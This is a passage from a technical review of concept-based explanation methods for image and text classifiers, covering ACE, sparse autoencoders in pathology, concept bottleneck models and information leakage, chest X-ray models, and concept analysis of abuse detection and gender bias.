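Yeh and colleagues also search for concepts by maximising completeness directly. Their method adjusts the directions so that the classifier recovers as much accuracy as possible, and it favours directions that closely match some image parts and differ from each other.

They tested it on artificial pictures with up to 15 kinds of shape, only five of which affected the correct labels. Each method had to find five concepts. Eight people tested each method. For each concept, they saw ten image parts and chose the shape that the parts had in common.

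| Method | Relevant shapes identified (of 5) | Answers that matched the most common answer (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| k-means on image parts | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Principal component analysis | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Maximising completeness | 5.0 | 5.0 |

People almost always agreed on what ACE's concepts showed, yet on average two of the five were irrelevant shapes or repeats. The agreement in the earlier study with 30 people therefore can't establish that a concept matters. The new method's perfect score is less impressive because Yeh and colleagues designed pictures in which five shapes fully determine the labels, which is exactly what their method looks for.

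On the animal photographs, the method found concepts that several classes share. A grass texture was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, and an oval head with large round eyes for rabbits, squirrels and weasels. ACE works on one class at a time, so it would not identify these concepts as shared.

### Planted errors in skin-cancer slides

*Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology* (Sauter, Lodde and colleagues, 2022) tests whether ACE can expose a faulty medical classifier. The researchers trained networks on deliberately flawed sets of skin tissue images. In one experiment, they drew a small red square in the corner of every picture that contained cancer. The network classified every test picture correctly, and ACE returned a cluster of red squares, obviously not a biological feature, as a significant concept for cancer.

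In another experiment, closer to a real problem, the melanoma pictures came from one collection and the other skin cancers from another, with different stains and scanners. This network also had perfect accuracy, and ACE found one significant concept, but its segments just looked like stained tissue. The team confirmed the cause by checking the source of each segment and finding that they all came from the same collection. A pathologist who saw only the segments might have labelled the concept as a type of tissue.

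ACE itself also introduced an error. The networks had not been trained on pictures with large grey areas, and they treated the outline of a segment against the grey background as a sign of cancer. The problem disappeared when Sauter and colleagues covered random parts of the training pictures with grey. But this requires retraining, so it doesn't help with a finished model.

The team had to choose the number of clusters by trial and error, because too many produced duplicates and too few produced mixtures. They conclude that ACE can reveal biases, except those that depend on position, since it shows segments without their location. They found some of its results less intuitive than those for everyday photographs. They knew which flaws to look for, so the study doesn't show whether a pathologist who didn't know would have found them.

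### Concepts in a network that outlines the heart

*Interpretability of a Deep Learning Model in the Application of Cardiac MRI* reports a less successful application. The network had learned to outline the two ventricles and the heart muscle in scans of 100 people, who were either healthy or had one of four heart conditions. The researchers wanted to know whether it had also learned concepts that distinguish the conditions.

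They found 65 clusters and selected 18 using rules similar to ACE's. Only 8 of the 18 received a valid TCAV score, compared with 25 of the 47 the rules rejected. The rules therefore did not help find concepts with significant scores, although they did remove clusters that came from a single patient.

For a typical cluster, the highest and lowest scores across the patient groups differed by only 3.4%. The researchers suggest that the concepts represent the heart's anatomy rather than disease, which makes sense because nobody had trained the network to diagnose disease. An algorithm can only find concepts that the network has learned, and these may not be the ones a doctor needs, even if many of the clusters are statistically significant.

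### Sparse autoencoders

K-means puts each segment into exactly one cluster, but a patch of tissue can show a gland, dark nuclei and a blurred edge at the same time. A sparse autoencoder allows for this. It is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. If x is the vector of activations, the autoencoder calculates

h = Wx + b, with negative values set to zero

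x̂ = h₁f₁ + h₂f₂ + h₃f₃ + …

Each f is a direction in activation space, like a CAV, and each h is the strength of that feature in the input. Training adjusts W, b and the directions to minimise

(x − x̂)² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …)

where the first term is the squared distance between x and its reconstruction. The second term penalises the use of many features. Suppose a layer has two units and the autoencoder has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can reconstruct the activations (3, 4) exactly by using the first direction with strength 3 and the second with strength 4, or by using only the third with strength 5. The penalty is 7λ in one case and 5λ in the other, so training favours the single feature. The hope is that such features correspond to properties people would recognise, but nothing in the formula guarantees it.

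Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025) used this method for pathology slides in *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification*. They cut the slides into patches and used an existing pathology network to turn each patch into 512 activations. Their autoencoder had room for 2,048 features, but only 74 were ever active across 7.7 million patches from lymph nodes and prostates. A typical patch activated about ten.

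For each feature, the team collected the ten patches that activated it most strongly, and pathologists named the feature. A pathologist judged that 75% of the features in the lymph node slides and 86% in the prostate slides captured a single pathological property. Sun and colleagues then trained a new classifier that computes each class score by adding up the features' contributions, so the exact contribution of each feature is visible.

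In the prostate classifier, three of the ten most influential features had no diagnostic meaning. They responded to blurred areas and the edges of the tissue. The team switched off the features they had identified as irrelevant and retrained the classifier.

| | Accuracy, lymph nodes | AUC, lymph nodes | Accuracy, prostate | AUC, prostate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.907 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.970 |
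| Irrelevant features off | 0.926 | 0.913 | 0.916 | 0.964 |

Performance hardly changed without these features, so the classifier did not need them. It can no longer use them directly, but other features may still contain traces of blur, and the team did not test the classifier on slides with more or less blur. The readable classifier was slightly worse than its competitors for prostates, where the best competing model reached an accuracy of 0.939 and another reached an AUC of 0.979.

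Features of this kind show what a network encodes, which may differ from what it uses. Muench, Thielmann and colleagues (2026) address this difference in *Concept-based explanation of gene expression prediction from H&E images*. Their model predicts gene activity at each location on a tissue slide from the slide's ordinary stained image. To find concepts, they combine a sparse autoencoder with relevance propagation, which divides a prediction among the units of earlier layers according to their contributions. They conclude that concepts derived from these contributions link the appearance of tissue to the predictions more directly than concepts derived from activations.

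The predictions were fairly accurate. The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, with a maximum of 1. For two subtypes of colorectal cancer, the model's F1 score was 0.872 for individual locations and 0.819 for whole samples. It fell to 0.770 in a separate collection. These scores do not measure the quality of the explanations, and relevance does not replace a causal test.

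### Who names a discovered concept

An algorithm returns a group of images or a direction, and someone still has to name it. In the ACE study, the researchers chose the names. *ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) runs ACE on all the ImageNet classes, groups similar concepts from different classes, and lets users without technical training name the groups. One group contains white fur from both Samoyed dogs and white wolves, which could help explain why a network confuses the two.

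Having experts name features becomes impractical as the number of features grows. *SCALE* (2026), a method for explaining cancer slide classifiers, has 12,288 features and treats each one as a possible tissue concept. Pathologists who looked at ten patches per feature would have to examine 122,880 patches. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) instead uses a vision-language model, which writes a description of each feature based on the images that activate it most strongly and the data attached to those images.

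Another option is to draw the concepts from a fixed vocabulary. In *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) extracted 989 terms from the captions of educational pathology videos and used them to describe what slide classifiers had learned. They tested the descriptions on 11 classes of tissue whose appearance is well known. A language model scored each description against a reference text that pathologists had checked, and its scores agreed closely with a pathologist's on a sample.

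| How the terms were chosen | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.09 |
| By similarity to each patch, all terms | 0.11 |
| By similarity to each patch, top 25 terms | 0.31 |
| Sparse combination of terms for each patch | 0.47 |
| Sparse combination of terms for the whole slide | 0.50 |

Choosing terms by similarity was no better than chance, because many unrelated terms lie close together in the model's space and an image resembles all of them a little. The sparse method instead selects a few terms that together explain the image, much as an autoencoder does with its features. Its score of 0.50 still leaves many errors and omissions. The vocabulary also brings back part of the original limitation, because if a classifier relied on something outside the 989 terms, the method would describe it using the nearest available words.

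### Noticing a wrong name

People usually name a feature after the images that activate it most, which are a small and extreme sample. The ten patches for each feature in the slide classifier came from a set of 20,000, and the feature may respond more weakly to something quite different in the other patches. If all ten share a second property, such as one hospital's stain, the name may describe the wrong property.

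Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, check feature names in two steps. They first look for the features whose activity best matches a human image label, such as "striped belly". They allow several features per label because an autoencoder may split this concept into one feature for stripes and another for bellies. A feature can also have gaps. For example, a general bird feature may stay inactive for a species that has its own feature.

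A feature could still match a label because it detects something that often accompanies what the label describes. The second step therefore uses pairs of artificial images that differ in one property, such as the same bird with a plain and a striped belly. If the name is right, the matched features should be active for the striped belly and inactive for the plain one. A feature that detects the usual background of striped birds would not change between the two images, which would show that the name is wrong.

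The team also ran their measures on autoencoders with random weights, which have learned nothing. Of the measures they examined, only their own reliably distinguished these from trained autoencoders. Autoencoders with more features matched the labels better but tended to respond less accurately to the changed images, so Klotz and colleagues recommend a moderate number of features. Their test needs labels and image pairs for every property, so it can check a proposed name for a feature but can't supply a name for an unfamiliar one. It also measures only what a feature encodes, not whether a classifier uses it.

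In pathology, researchers can sometimes check a feature's name against a laboratory measurement. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) compares features with the cell types identified by gene expression in the same tissue, and gives lower scores to features that respond to several types. Such a comparison could reveal that a feature named "lymphocytes" also responds to other small, round cells. It would not help with a feature named "out of focus", because gene expression doesn't measure blur.

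## Concepts built into the classifier

In a concept bottleneck model, designers choose the concepts before training and build them into the network. Naming features and fitting directions, by contrast, both start from a network that is already trained.

Early models of this kind, for recognising faces and animals, were less accurate than ordinary neural networks. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), including Been Kim, revived the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models*.

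### From picture to concepts to class

The model works in two steps:

x → c → y

To build concepts into a classifier, Koh and colleagues take an ordinary network, resize one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and train each unit to match a concept label. The part before this layer, g, turns the picture x into a list of predicted concept values, c. The part after it, f, turns c into the class y, so the prediction is f(g(x)). Training requires pictures labelled with both concepts and classes, but the finished model needs only the picture.

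There are three ways to train the two parts:

- In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts from pictures, and f learns to predict the class from the correct concept labels.
- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from the values that g predicts, including its mistakes.
- In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising the class error plus λ times the concept error. A small λ allows the concept values to drift away from their labels if this improves the classification.

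### Bird species and knee X-rays

Koh and colleagues tested the models on two tasks. The first was to grade osteoarthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space. The second was to classify 11,788 bird photographs into 200 species, using 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The knee errors in the table are root mean square errors, which give the typical size of a mistake in the grade.

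| Model | Error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The concept step did not reduce accuracy on the knee X-rays, probably because radiologists use the same ten signs to assign the grade. The sequential model matched the ordinary network's accuracy when trained on about a quarter of the X-rays. On the birds, the concept step raised the error rate by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

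The bottleneck models also predicted the concepts better than linear classifiers fitted to an ordinary network's activations, the method TCAV uses to find its directions. For the bird attributes, the bottleneck models' error was about 3%, compared with 9% for the linear classifiers. If practitioners already know which concepts they want, training a network on them is more reliable than relying on an ordinary network to have learned them.

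In another experiment, the team pasted each bird species onto its own type of scenery for training and changed the pairings for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, while the joint bottleneck model still misidentified 48.2%. Species with different backgrounds share attributes such as black wings, so the background is a poor guide to any one attribute.

### Correcting one concept

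A person who sees that a predicted concept is wrong can replace its value and let the model decide again. Suppose a model distinguishes zebras from horses using two concepts, with values between 0 and 1:

zebra score = 6 × stripes + 2 × hooves − 3

horse score = −2 × stripes + 2 × hooves + 1

For a zebra in deep shade, the model predicts 0.2 for stripes and 0.9 for hooves. The zebra score is 1.2 + 1.8 − 3 = 0, and the horse score is −0.4 + 1.8 + 1 = 2.4. With only these two classes, the softmax gives "zebra" a probability of 8%. If someone changes stripes to 1, the zebra score becomes 4.8 and the horse score 0.8, and the probability of "zebra" rises to 98%. Changing hooves to 1 would raise both scores by 0.2 and leave the probabilities unchanged.

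On the knee X-rays, replacing two predicted concepts with the radiologists' values reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did best when the team replaced all ten concepts, because its second part had learned from correct values. In a joint model with a very small λ, corrections slightly increased the error. Accuracy on the birds also improved substantially, but only after the team corrected several groups of attributes (all the wing colours, for example, formed one group).

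The correct values in these tests came from the datasets rather than from people. For the birds, this makes corrections look more useful than they would be in practice, because Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes, by majority vote over the original labels. A full set of correct attributes therefore practically identifies the species. They acknowledge that the results are optimistic, because real observers make mistakes and birds of one species vary.

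A correction changes only a value inside the model. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. Correcting the value for swelling could make the predicted grade more accurate, although treating the swelling would not change the disease.

### Extra information in a concept value

The second part of a concept bottleneck model receives only the concept values, so these values are sufficient for the output, and changing one of them shows its exact effect. For this reason, such models are often said to explain themselves. This answers two questions that TCAV leaves open, but only for the numbers in the concept layer. The answers apply to stripes only if the number labelled "stripes" contains no other information.

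A number between 0 and 1 can contain more information than whether a concept is present. Suppose the stripes unit gives 0.02 for every horse and 0.08 for every cow. Both values mean "no stripes", so the concept accuracy is perfect, but the second part of the classifier can use the difference to tell horses from cows. Researchers call such extra information "leakage".

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found strong signs of it in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* They trained joint knee models with only one concept each and compared each with a model that received the radiologists' value for the same concept. Across the ten concepts, the joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, while the models given the radiologists' values had errors between 0.59 and 0.80. The predicted concepts were more useful than the radiologists' values, which is possible only if they carried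 other information about the grade. The best joint model with one concept was almost as accurate as the joint model with all ten, whose error was 0.42.

Sequential and independent training gave errors much closer to those for the true values, so Margeloiu and colleagues blamed joint training. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that sequential training can leak too. Their task was to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all 4s and 5s from the data, so the correct answer for both concepts was always "no" and could not help. A network that received the predicted probabilities should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69%.

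The probabilities still varied a little from digit to digit, and this variation followed the main differences between the pictures. The values for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the single direction that best summarises the pictures, and that direction alone separates odd from even digits with 86% accuracy.

A missing concept makes leakage worse. In another experiment, the class depended on whether at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. A classifier given the true values of those two could reach an AUC of 0.875. The joint model reached 0.999, so its two concept values must have carried information about the third quantity. An analyst who read the model's weights would also have overestimated the importance of one of the two concepts.

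### Wing patterns and whole birds

A concept unit can also give the right value for the wrong reason. Margeloiu and colleagues computed saliency maps for individual concepts in the bird models. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" did not highlight the legs. Independent training did not help. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that different concepts often have similar maps. A map that looks right for one concept may therefore be misleading.

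Margeloiu and colleagues admit that saliency maps are uncertain evidence, but the way the birds were labelled gives a good reason to expect this result. All birds of a species have the same attribute labels, so a network can recognise the species from its overall appearance and output the matching wing pattern even if the wing is hidden. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) argues that labelling each picture separately, and marking a concept only where it is visible, would make the test fairer.

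### Yes-or-no concepts and linked concepts

The simplest way to reduce leakage is to pass on only "yes" or "no" for each concept. The horse and the cow would then both get "no stripes". Mahinpei and colleagues warn that this does not fully prevent leakage, because even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture a lot about simple pictures.

Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested the remedy by shuffling the concept labels among the training pictures and retraining the models. A model that relies on what the concepts mean should then do no better than chance. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the yes-or-no model's accuracy fell to 1%, exactly chance. The remedy lowered accuracy slightly, by 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points on three sets of photographs, compared with models that pass on probabilities.

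Park's own model also uses yes-or-no concepts but accounts for which ones occur together. It sorts pictures into groups with similar attributes, such as birds that are black all over. If someone confirms a black crown, the all-black group becomes more likely, and so do a black throat and black underparts. Five corrections raised accuracy on the birds from 72.4% to 96.9%, while the ordinary yes-or-no model reached 76.8%. The shared labels within each species probably contribute to this gain.

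Park also simulated users who gave a wrong answer one time in five. The model's average accuracy over the course of the corrections was 82.3% when it treated every answer as correct and 93.7% when it allowed for mistakes. Allowing for mistakes requires the users' error rate, which a hospital would first have to estimate.

### Leaving a way around the concepts

Strict bottlenecks work badly when important concepts are missing. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) gave bird models only 22 attributes. An independent model identified 47.6% of the birds, while a model with 500 additional unnamed units identified 73.3% and predicted the named attributes about equally well.

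Espinosa Zarlenga argues that such leakage can be harmless if the model still responds properly to corrections. To encourage this, training adds a penalty for errors that remain after all the named concepts are set to their correct values. With the penalty, an average of 4.3 of the five most important inputs for each species matched those in the strict model, compared with 2.0 without it.

This is reasonable if accuracy matters most, but the named concepts no longer fully explain the model's decision, which also depends on 500 other units whose meaning nobody knows. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that the concepts in a strict model also explain the task only partly if there are too few of them. That is true, but all the inputs to the strict model's decision are named.

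Correcting only some of the concepts can also make a model's predictions worse. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) trained bird classifiers with unnamed units on 80 sets of 50 attributes and corrected the attributes in 512 random orders. Espinosa Zarlenga, a co-author, had proposed a penalty that covers only the case where every concept is correct. With this penalty, the fully corrected models did better than uncorrected ones, but 91.2% of the orders at some point raised the average error above its level with no corrections.

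One likely reason is that the second part of the model learns to combine the unnamed units with the usual mistakes in the concept values. Correcting only some of the values then creates combinations that never occurred in training. Verghese and colleagues added a penalty for each correction that increases the error, which lowered the share of harmful correction orders to 51.4% and reduced the average peak harm by 93%. The harm was small to begin with, but a doctor would usually correct only a few concepts, so the error after a few corrections matters more than the error after all of them.

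Leakage scores alone can't identify a good model. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports the leakage of four designs, and the one with the lowest score predicts the class from the picture instead of from its concepts. That model's concept values contain almost no extra information because the decision does not depend on them.

### Concepts from a language model

The main drawback of a concept bottleneck is that its training images need labels for the concepts as well as the class. The retinopathy model of Storås and Sundgaard performed poorly because few photographs had both kinds of label. But missing concept labels don't always reduce accuracy much. When Park randomly removed 70% of the concept labels for the birds, the accuracy of the yes-or-no model fell only from 67.3% to 65.5%. Other photographs of the same species still had the missing labels, so accuracy might fall further with medical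 data.

Label-free models do without human labels. A language model writes a list of concepts for the classes, and a program filters the list. A CLIP-type vision-language model then scores how well each concept matches each picture, and the concept layer learns to reproduce these scores. The list for CIFAR-100 contains 892 concepts.

In Park's shuffling test, the label-free model was right 64.8% of the time with the proper scores and 65.3% with scores that belonged to other pictures. Its accuracy is therefore no evidence that the concepts mean what their names suggest. Earlier tests of post hoc bottlenecks found something similar, with random directions working about as well as named ones. The label-free method has a filter that drops concepts the network fails to learn, which Park had to switch off because it would have removed every shuffled concept. The filter therefore offers some protection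 against completely meaningless labels.

On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, 50 corrections reduced the label-free model's accuracy from 86.7% to 77.8%, while the yes-or-no model improved from 86.8% to 89.3%. Part of the drop may come from the test, because the label-free model uses continuous scores and an experimenter has to choose which number means "present".

The only check against the image is the automatic matching score, which compares a phrase with the whole picture. A high score for "has a long tail" doesn't show that the tail is visible, since the phrase may just fit that kind of animal. Even the "correct" values in Park's experiments on these photographs came from CLIP, so a correction replaced one automatic judgement with another. People would have to label at least a sample of the pictures to find out whether the concepts are right.

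### Signs in chest X-rays

Radiologists routinely write down what they see in an X-ray, so their reports can supply concept labels with little extra work. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) used such reports in *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*. A radiologist listed the relevant signs in about 20 minutes, and a program searched the reports for matching phrases, ignoring statements that a sign was absent. The resulting model, XpertXAI, predicts 17 signs, such as a mass or a nodule, and uses them to classify an X-ray as healthy or as showing one of five lung and heart conditions. The dataset had 35,893 X-rays with reports.

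XpertXAI had an F1 score of 0.866, compared with 0.792 for a bottleneck that found its concepts without expert help and 0.740 for an ordinary network. The last figure is doubtful because it is higher than both the network's precision (0.555) and its recall (0.731), which is impossible unless the team averaged the measures differently across the classes. An F1 score calculated from those two values would be 0.63, which would make XpertXAI's advantage larger.

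One radiologist rated the explanations for 40 X-rays with cancer and 20 healthy ones. The radiologist gave the top rating to all of XpertXAI's explanations for healthy X-rays and most of those for X-rays with cancer, but mostly gave the lowest rating to heat maps from three post hoc methods. The comparison is biased toward XpertXAI because its explanations use terms that a radiologist chose. Each explanation consists of the two signs with the highest predicted probabilities, which are not necessarily the two that most affected the diagnosis. A radiologist can judge whether the signs are present, but this does not test how the model used them.

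Some of the signs explain very little because they mostly repeat the diagnosis. "Effusion" is a sign of pleural effusion, and "enlarged heart" is a sign of cardiomegaly, the medical term for an enlarged heart.

*Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026) describes XpertCausal, a newer model by the same team that reverses the direction of the second step. Diseases cause signs, so the model estimates how likely each disease is to produce each sign, then uses Bayes' rule to work back from the signs to the diseases. Suppose pneumonia produces opacities (cloudy areas) with probability 0.6 and heart failure with probability 0.5. If a patient has both and nothing else can cause opacities, the probability of seeing them is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A radiologist's table determines which diseases may produce which signs, and training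 adjusts only the strengths of those links. The explanations list the signs that contributed most to the diagnosis.

| Model | F1 score | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| XpertCausal | 0.711 | 0.797 |
| Same design, links learned from data alone | 0.685 | 0.763 |
| XpertXAI | 0.680 | 0.736 |
| Ordinary network | 0.612 | 0.683 |

The radiologist's table improved the results slightly, and all three concept models did better than the ordinary network. But XpertXAI's F1 score was much lower than the 0.866 reported the year before. The team had changed the disease labels, reduced the signs to 11 and reselected the X-rays, so the two papers' scores are not comparable. In the newer data, both the signs and the diagnoses come from phrases in the same reports, which may favour models that connect the two.

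Neither evaluation tests what happens when a doctor corrects a sign. Koh and colleagues suggested in 2020 that a radiologist working with a bottleneck model might outperform either one alone, and noted that showing this would require careful studies with people.

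## Concepts in text classifiers

Text classifiers also turn their input into activations and class scores, so analysts can apply the same concept methods to them. A program splits the text into words or parts of words and looks up a vector for each one. A language model such as BERT or RoBERTa combines these vectors, layer by layer, into activations for the whole text, and a final layer turns those into class scores.

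Concepts in text are harder to identify than visual concepts such as stripes. A diner can express "the food was good" by praising the lobster or promising to come back, and the two sentences may share no words. Words also can't be changed by tiny amounts, the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter, so a small step in activation space usually corresponds to no text. Text is much easier to edit, though. Removing the stripes from a photo of a zebra requires an image generator, but anyone can change "the food was good" to "the food was bad", which makes causal tests more practical.

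### Four concepts in film reviews

Yeh and colleagues applied their method of maximising completeness to a network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. They trained it on 37,500 reviews, and it classified 90% of the test reviews correctly. They used passages of ten consecutive words instead of parts of images. The method returned four concepts, and the team listed the most frequent words in the 500 passages closest to each.

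| Concept | Typical words | ConceptSHAP | Average score after adding passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst, ever, awful, waste | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| 2 | not, too, even, never | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| 3 | like, love, good, character | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| 4 | excellent, perfectly, wonderful, hilarious | 0.141 | 0.678 |

The completeness was 0.97, so the network could still classify about 89% of the reviews correctly from the four concepts alone. The ConceptSHAP values should also add up to 0.97, but they add up to 0.90. High completeness means less in a task with only two classes. The first and fourth concepts practically restate "negative" and "positive", and a single direction for "negative review" might have given nearly the same completeness. The third concept is hard to name. Yeh and colleagues think it covers discussion of the plot, but its most frequent words appear only 19 times in 500 passages.

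For the last column, the team added five passages from one concept to the end of every test review. Before this, the average score was 0.516, where 1 is positive. All four concepts moved it as expected. This is close to a causal test, since the rest of each review stayed the same, but it tests the added words and not the concept's direction itself. The second concept has the highest ConceptSHAP value, yet its passages lowered the score much less than those of the first. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the second concept helps the network recognise mildly negative reviews, which the first may miss.

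### Explicit and implicit abuse

Programs that moderate online discussions have to recognise new kinds of abuse. *Understanding Abuse* (2017) distinguishes explicit abuse, such as racial slurs, from implicit abuse, which readers may recognise only if they know the context. In *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* (2022), Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko tested whether classifiers trained before the COVID-19 pandemic respond to both kinds of abuse in anti-Asian tweets about the pandemic.

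In the COVID-HATE collection of tweets, 85% of the abusive tweets were explicit, compared with 8% of those the researchers labelled in the East-Asian Prejudice collection. A classifier trained on Wikipedia comments had an AUC of 0.74 on COVID-HATE and 0.64 on East-Asian Prejudice. It missed tweets such as one that called the virus a Chinese biological attack.

To explain the difference, the team defined six concepts with 100 tweets each and computed TCAV scores for the class "abusive". They first fitted the concept activation vectors (CAVs) with linear classifiers, but the results depended so much on the choice of random tweets that they were not reproducible. So they instead averaged the activations of five randomly chosen concept tweets and repeated this 1,000 times. The table shows the average scores for three classifiers, named after their training data.

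| Concept | Wikipedia comments | Tweets from before the pandemic | East-Asian Prejudice tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tweets | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| COVID-19, not hateful | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Explicit anti-Asian abuse | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Implicit abuse, East-Asian Prejudice | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Implicit abuse, COVID-HATE | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| General hate | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

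The two older classifiers responded to explicit abuse but not significantly to implicit abuse, which is consistent with their accuracy. The third classifier responded to both. Its training tweets came from the same collection as one set of implicit examples, so a shared style could explain its score of 0.87 on that set, but not its score of 0.70 on examples from the other collection.

Nejadgholi and colleagues interpret the TCAV scores of 0 as no association, but a score of 0 normally means that a step along the concept direction lowers the class score for every input. Their directions are averages computed without a contrast set, so each one includes whatever all tweets have in common, and a step towards an ordinary tweet apparently lowers the abuse score. Suppose this common part changes the score by −1 and the part specific to implicit abuse changes it by +0.8. The total change is −0.2,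 so the TCAV score is 0 even though the part specific to implicit abuse raised the abuse score. A score of 0 therefore shows that any increase from the concept itself was too small to outweigh the decrease from the common part.

The team also used the scores to choose new training data. They averaged each new tweet with two explicitly abusive ones and checked how far the TCAV score fell. Adding the 3,000 tweets with the lowest scores to the Wikipedia data raised the F1 score on East-Asian Prejudice tweets from 0.27 to 0.61. The usual method, which picks the tweets on which the classifier is least confident, reached 0.54 with 4,000 tweets, and adding all 16,000 training tweets reached 0.58. This is good evidence that the scores are useful, but weaker evidence that implicit abuse caused the improvement, because 81% of the available tweets were not abusive and many of those probably had low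 scores too.

### Surgeons and nurses in online biographies

For *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 short biographies from the web, of people in 28 occupations. They removed each biography's first sentence, which names the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. The simplest classifier's only input was which words occur in a biography. It correctly classified 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those it classified correctly, so a recruiter who relied on it would find an even smaller share of women among surgeons.

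As a causal test, the team removed first names and swapped words such as "he" and "she". This changed the predicted occupation for 5.5% of the biographies with the simplest classifier and for 12.2% with one based on word vectors. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the swap measures the effect of these words, not what the classifier would predict if the person were of the other gender, since someone of the other gender might have written a different biography.

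They then deleted the names and pronouns and retrained the classifiers. Overall accuracy stayed about the same and the gaps between men and women shrank, but some remained large. A neural network still predicted the person's gender correctly 68.2% of the time, in a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. The words most predictive of gender included "women", "husband" and "mother".

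Words like these can affect a prediction even if the text never states the person's gender. Suppose a biography that mentions patients and surgery fits a nurse and a surgeon equally well. If 4% of nurses' biographies and 1% of surgeons' mention a husband, the word raises the probability of "nurse" from 50% to 80%. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that their neural network gave more attention weight to "women" when it had no names or pronouns. Attention weights show how much weight a network gives each word when it combines them, but they are uncertain evidence of what affects the output, as Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023) note in their paper on *COCKATIEL*, a method for discovering concepts in text classifiers.

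Later work looked for gender inside the models. In *TaCo* (2023), Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues found that RoBERTa could predict gender from the biographies with 99% accuracy, and with 90% after they removed the explicit clues. These figures are not comparable with the 68.2%, because the team did not report balancing the occupations, and occupation is also a clue to gender.

TaCo splits the activations of an occupation classifier into 20 directions, which serve as concepts. It varies the strength of each concept and measures how much the predictions of gender and occupation change. It then deletes the concepts that matter most for gender relative to occupation, and retrains the last part of the classifier. Earlier removal methods had hidden gender from linear classifiers, but a small nonlinear network could still recover it. After TaCo, the same kind of network recovered much less, with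 little loss of accuracy on occupations. But some concepts carried information about both gender and occupation, so deleting them to remove gender could also remove information about occupation. The main results measure how well gender can be predicted from the activations, so they do not show whether the classifier now recognises female surgeons as often as male ones.

### Probes and concepts that a classifier ignores

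In research on language models, a probe is a classifier that predicts a concept from a model's activations. The linear classifier used to find a CAV is one example. A probe may succeed by using something correlated with the concept, as with white coats and gender, so its success does not prove that the model has the concept.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved the stronger result, in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, that a probe for gender may still use occupation even if the activations represent gender perfectly and separately from occupation. In the following example, the first activation is positive for nurses, the second is positive for women, and the occupation classifier uses only the first.

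| Person | Activations | After removing the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Male surgeon | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Female surgeon | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Male nurse | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

A probe could separate women from men using the second activation alone, with the closest people at a distance of 1 from the boundary. But a support vector machine maximizes the distance from the boundary to the closest points, so it finds the direction (0.71, 0.71), which increases that distance to 1.41. This "female" direction weights occupation as much as gender. A step along it raises the nurse score for everyone, so "female" has a TCAV score of 1 for nurses although the classifier doesn't use gender.

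The last column shows why deleting the direction does not help. The female nurse and the male surgeon now have identical activations, so the classifier can't tell their occupations apart. An analyst who saw its accuracy fall might conclude that it had relied on gender. Researchers draw this kind of conclusion when they use a method called amnesic probing.

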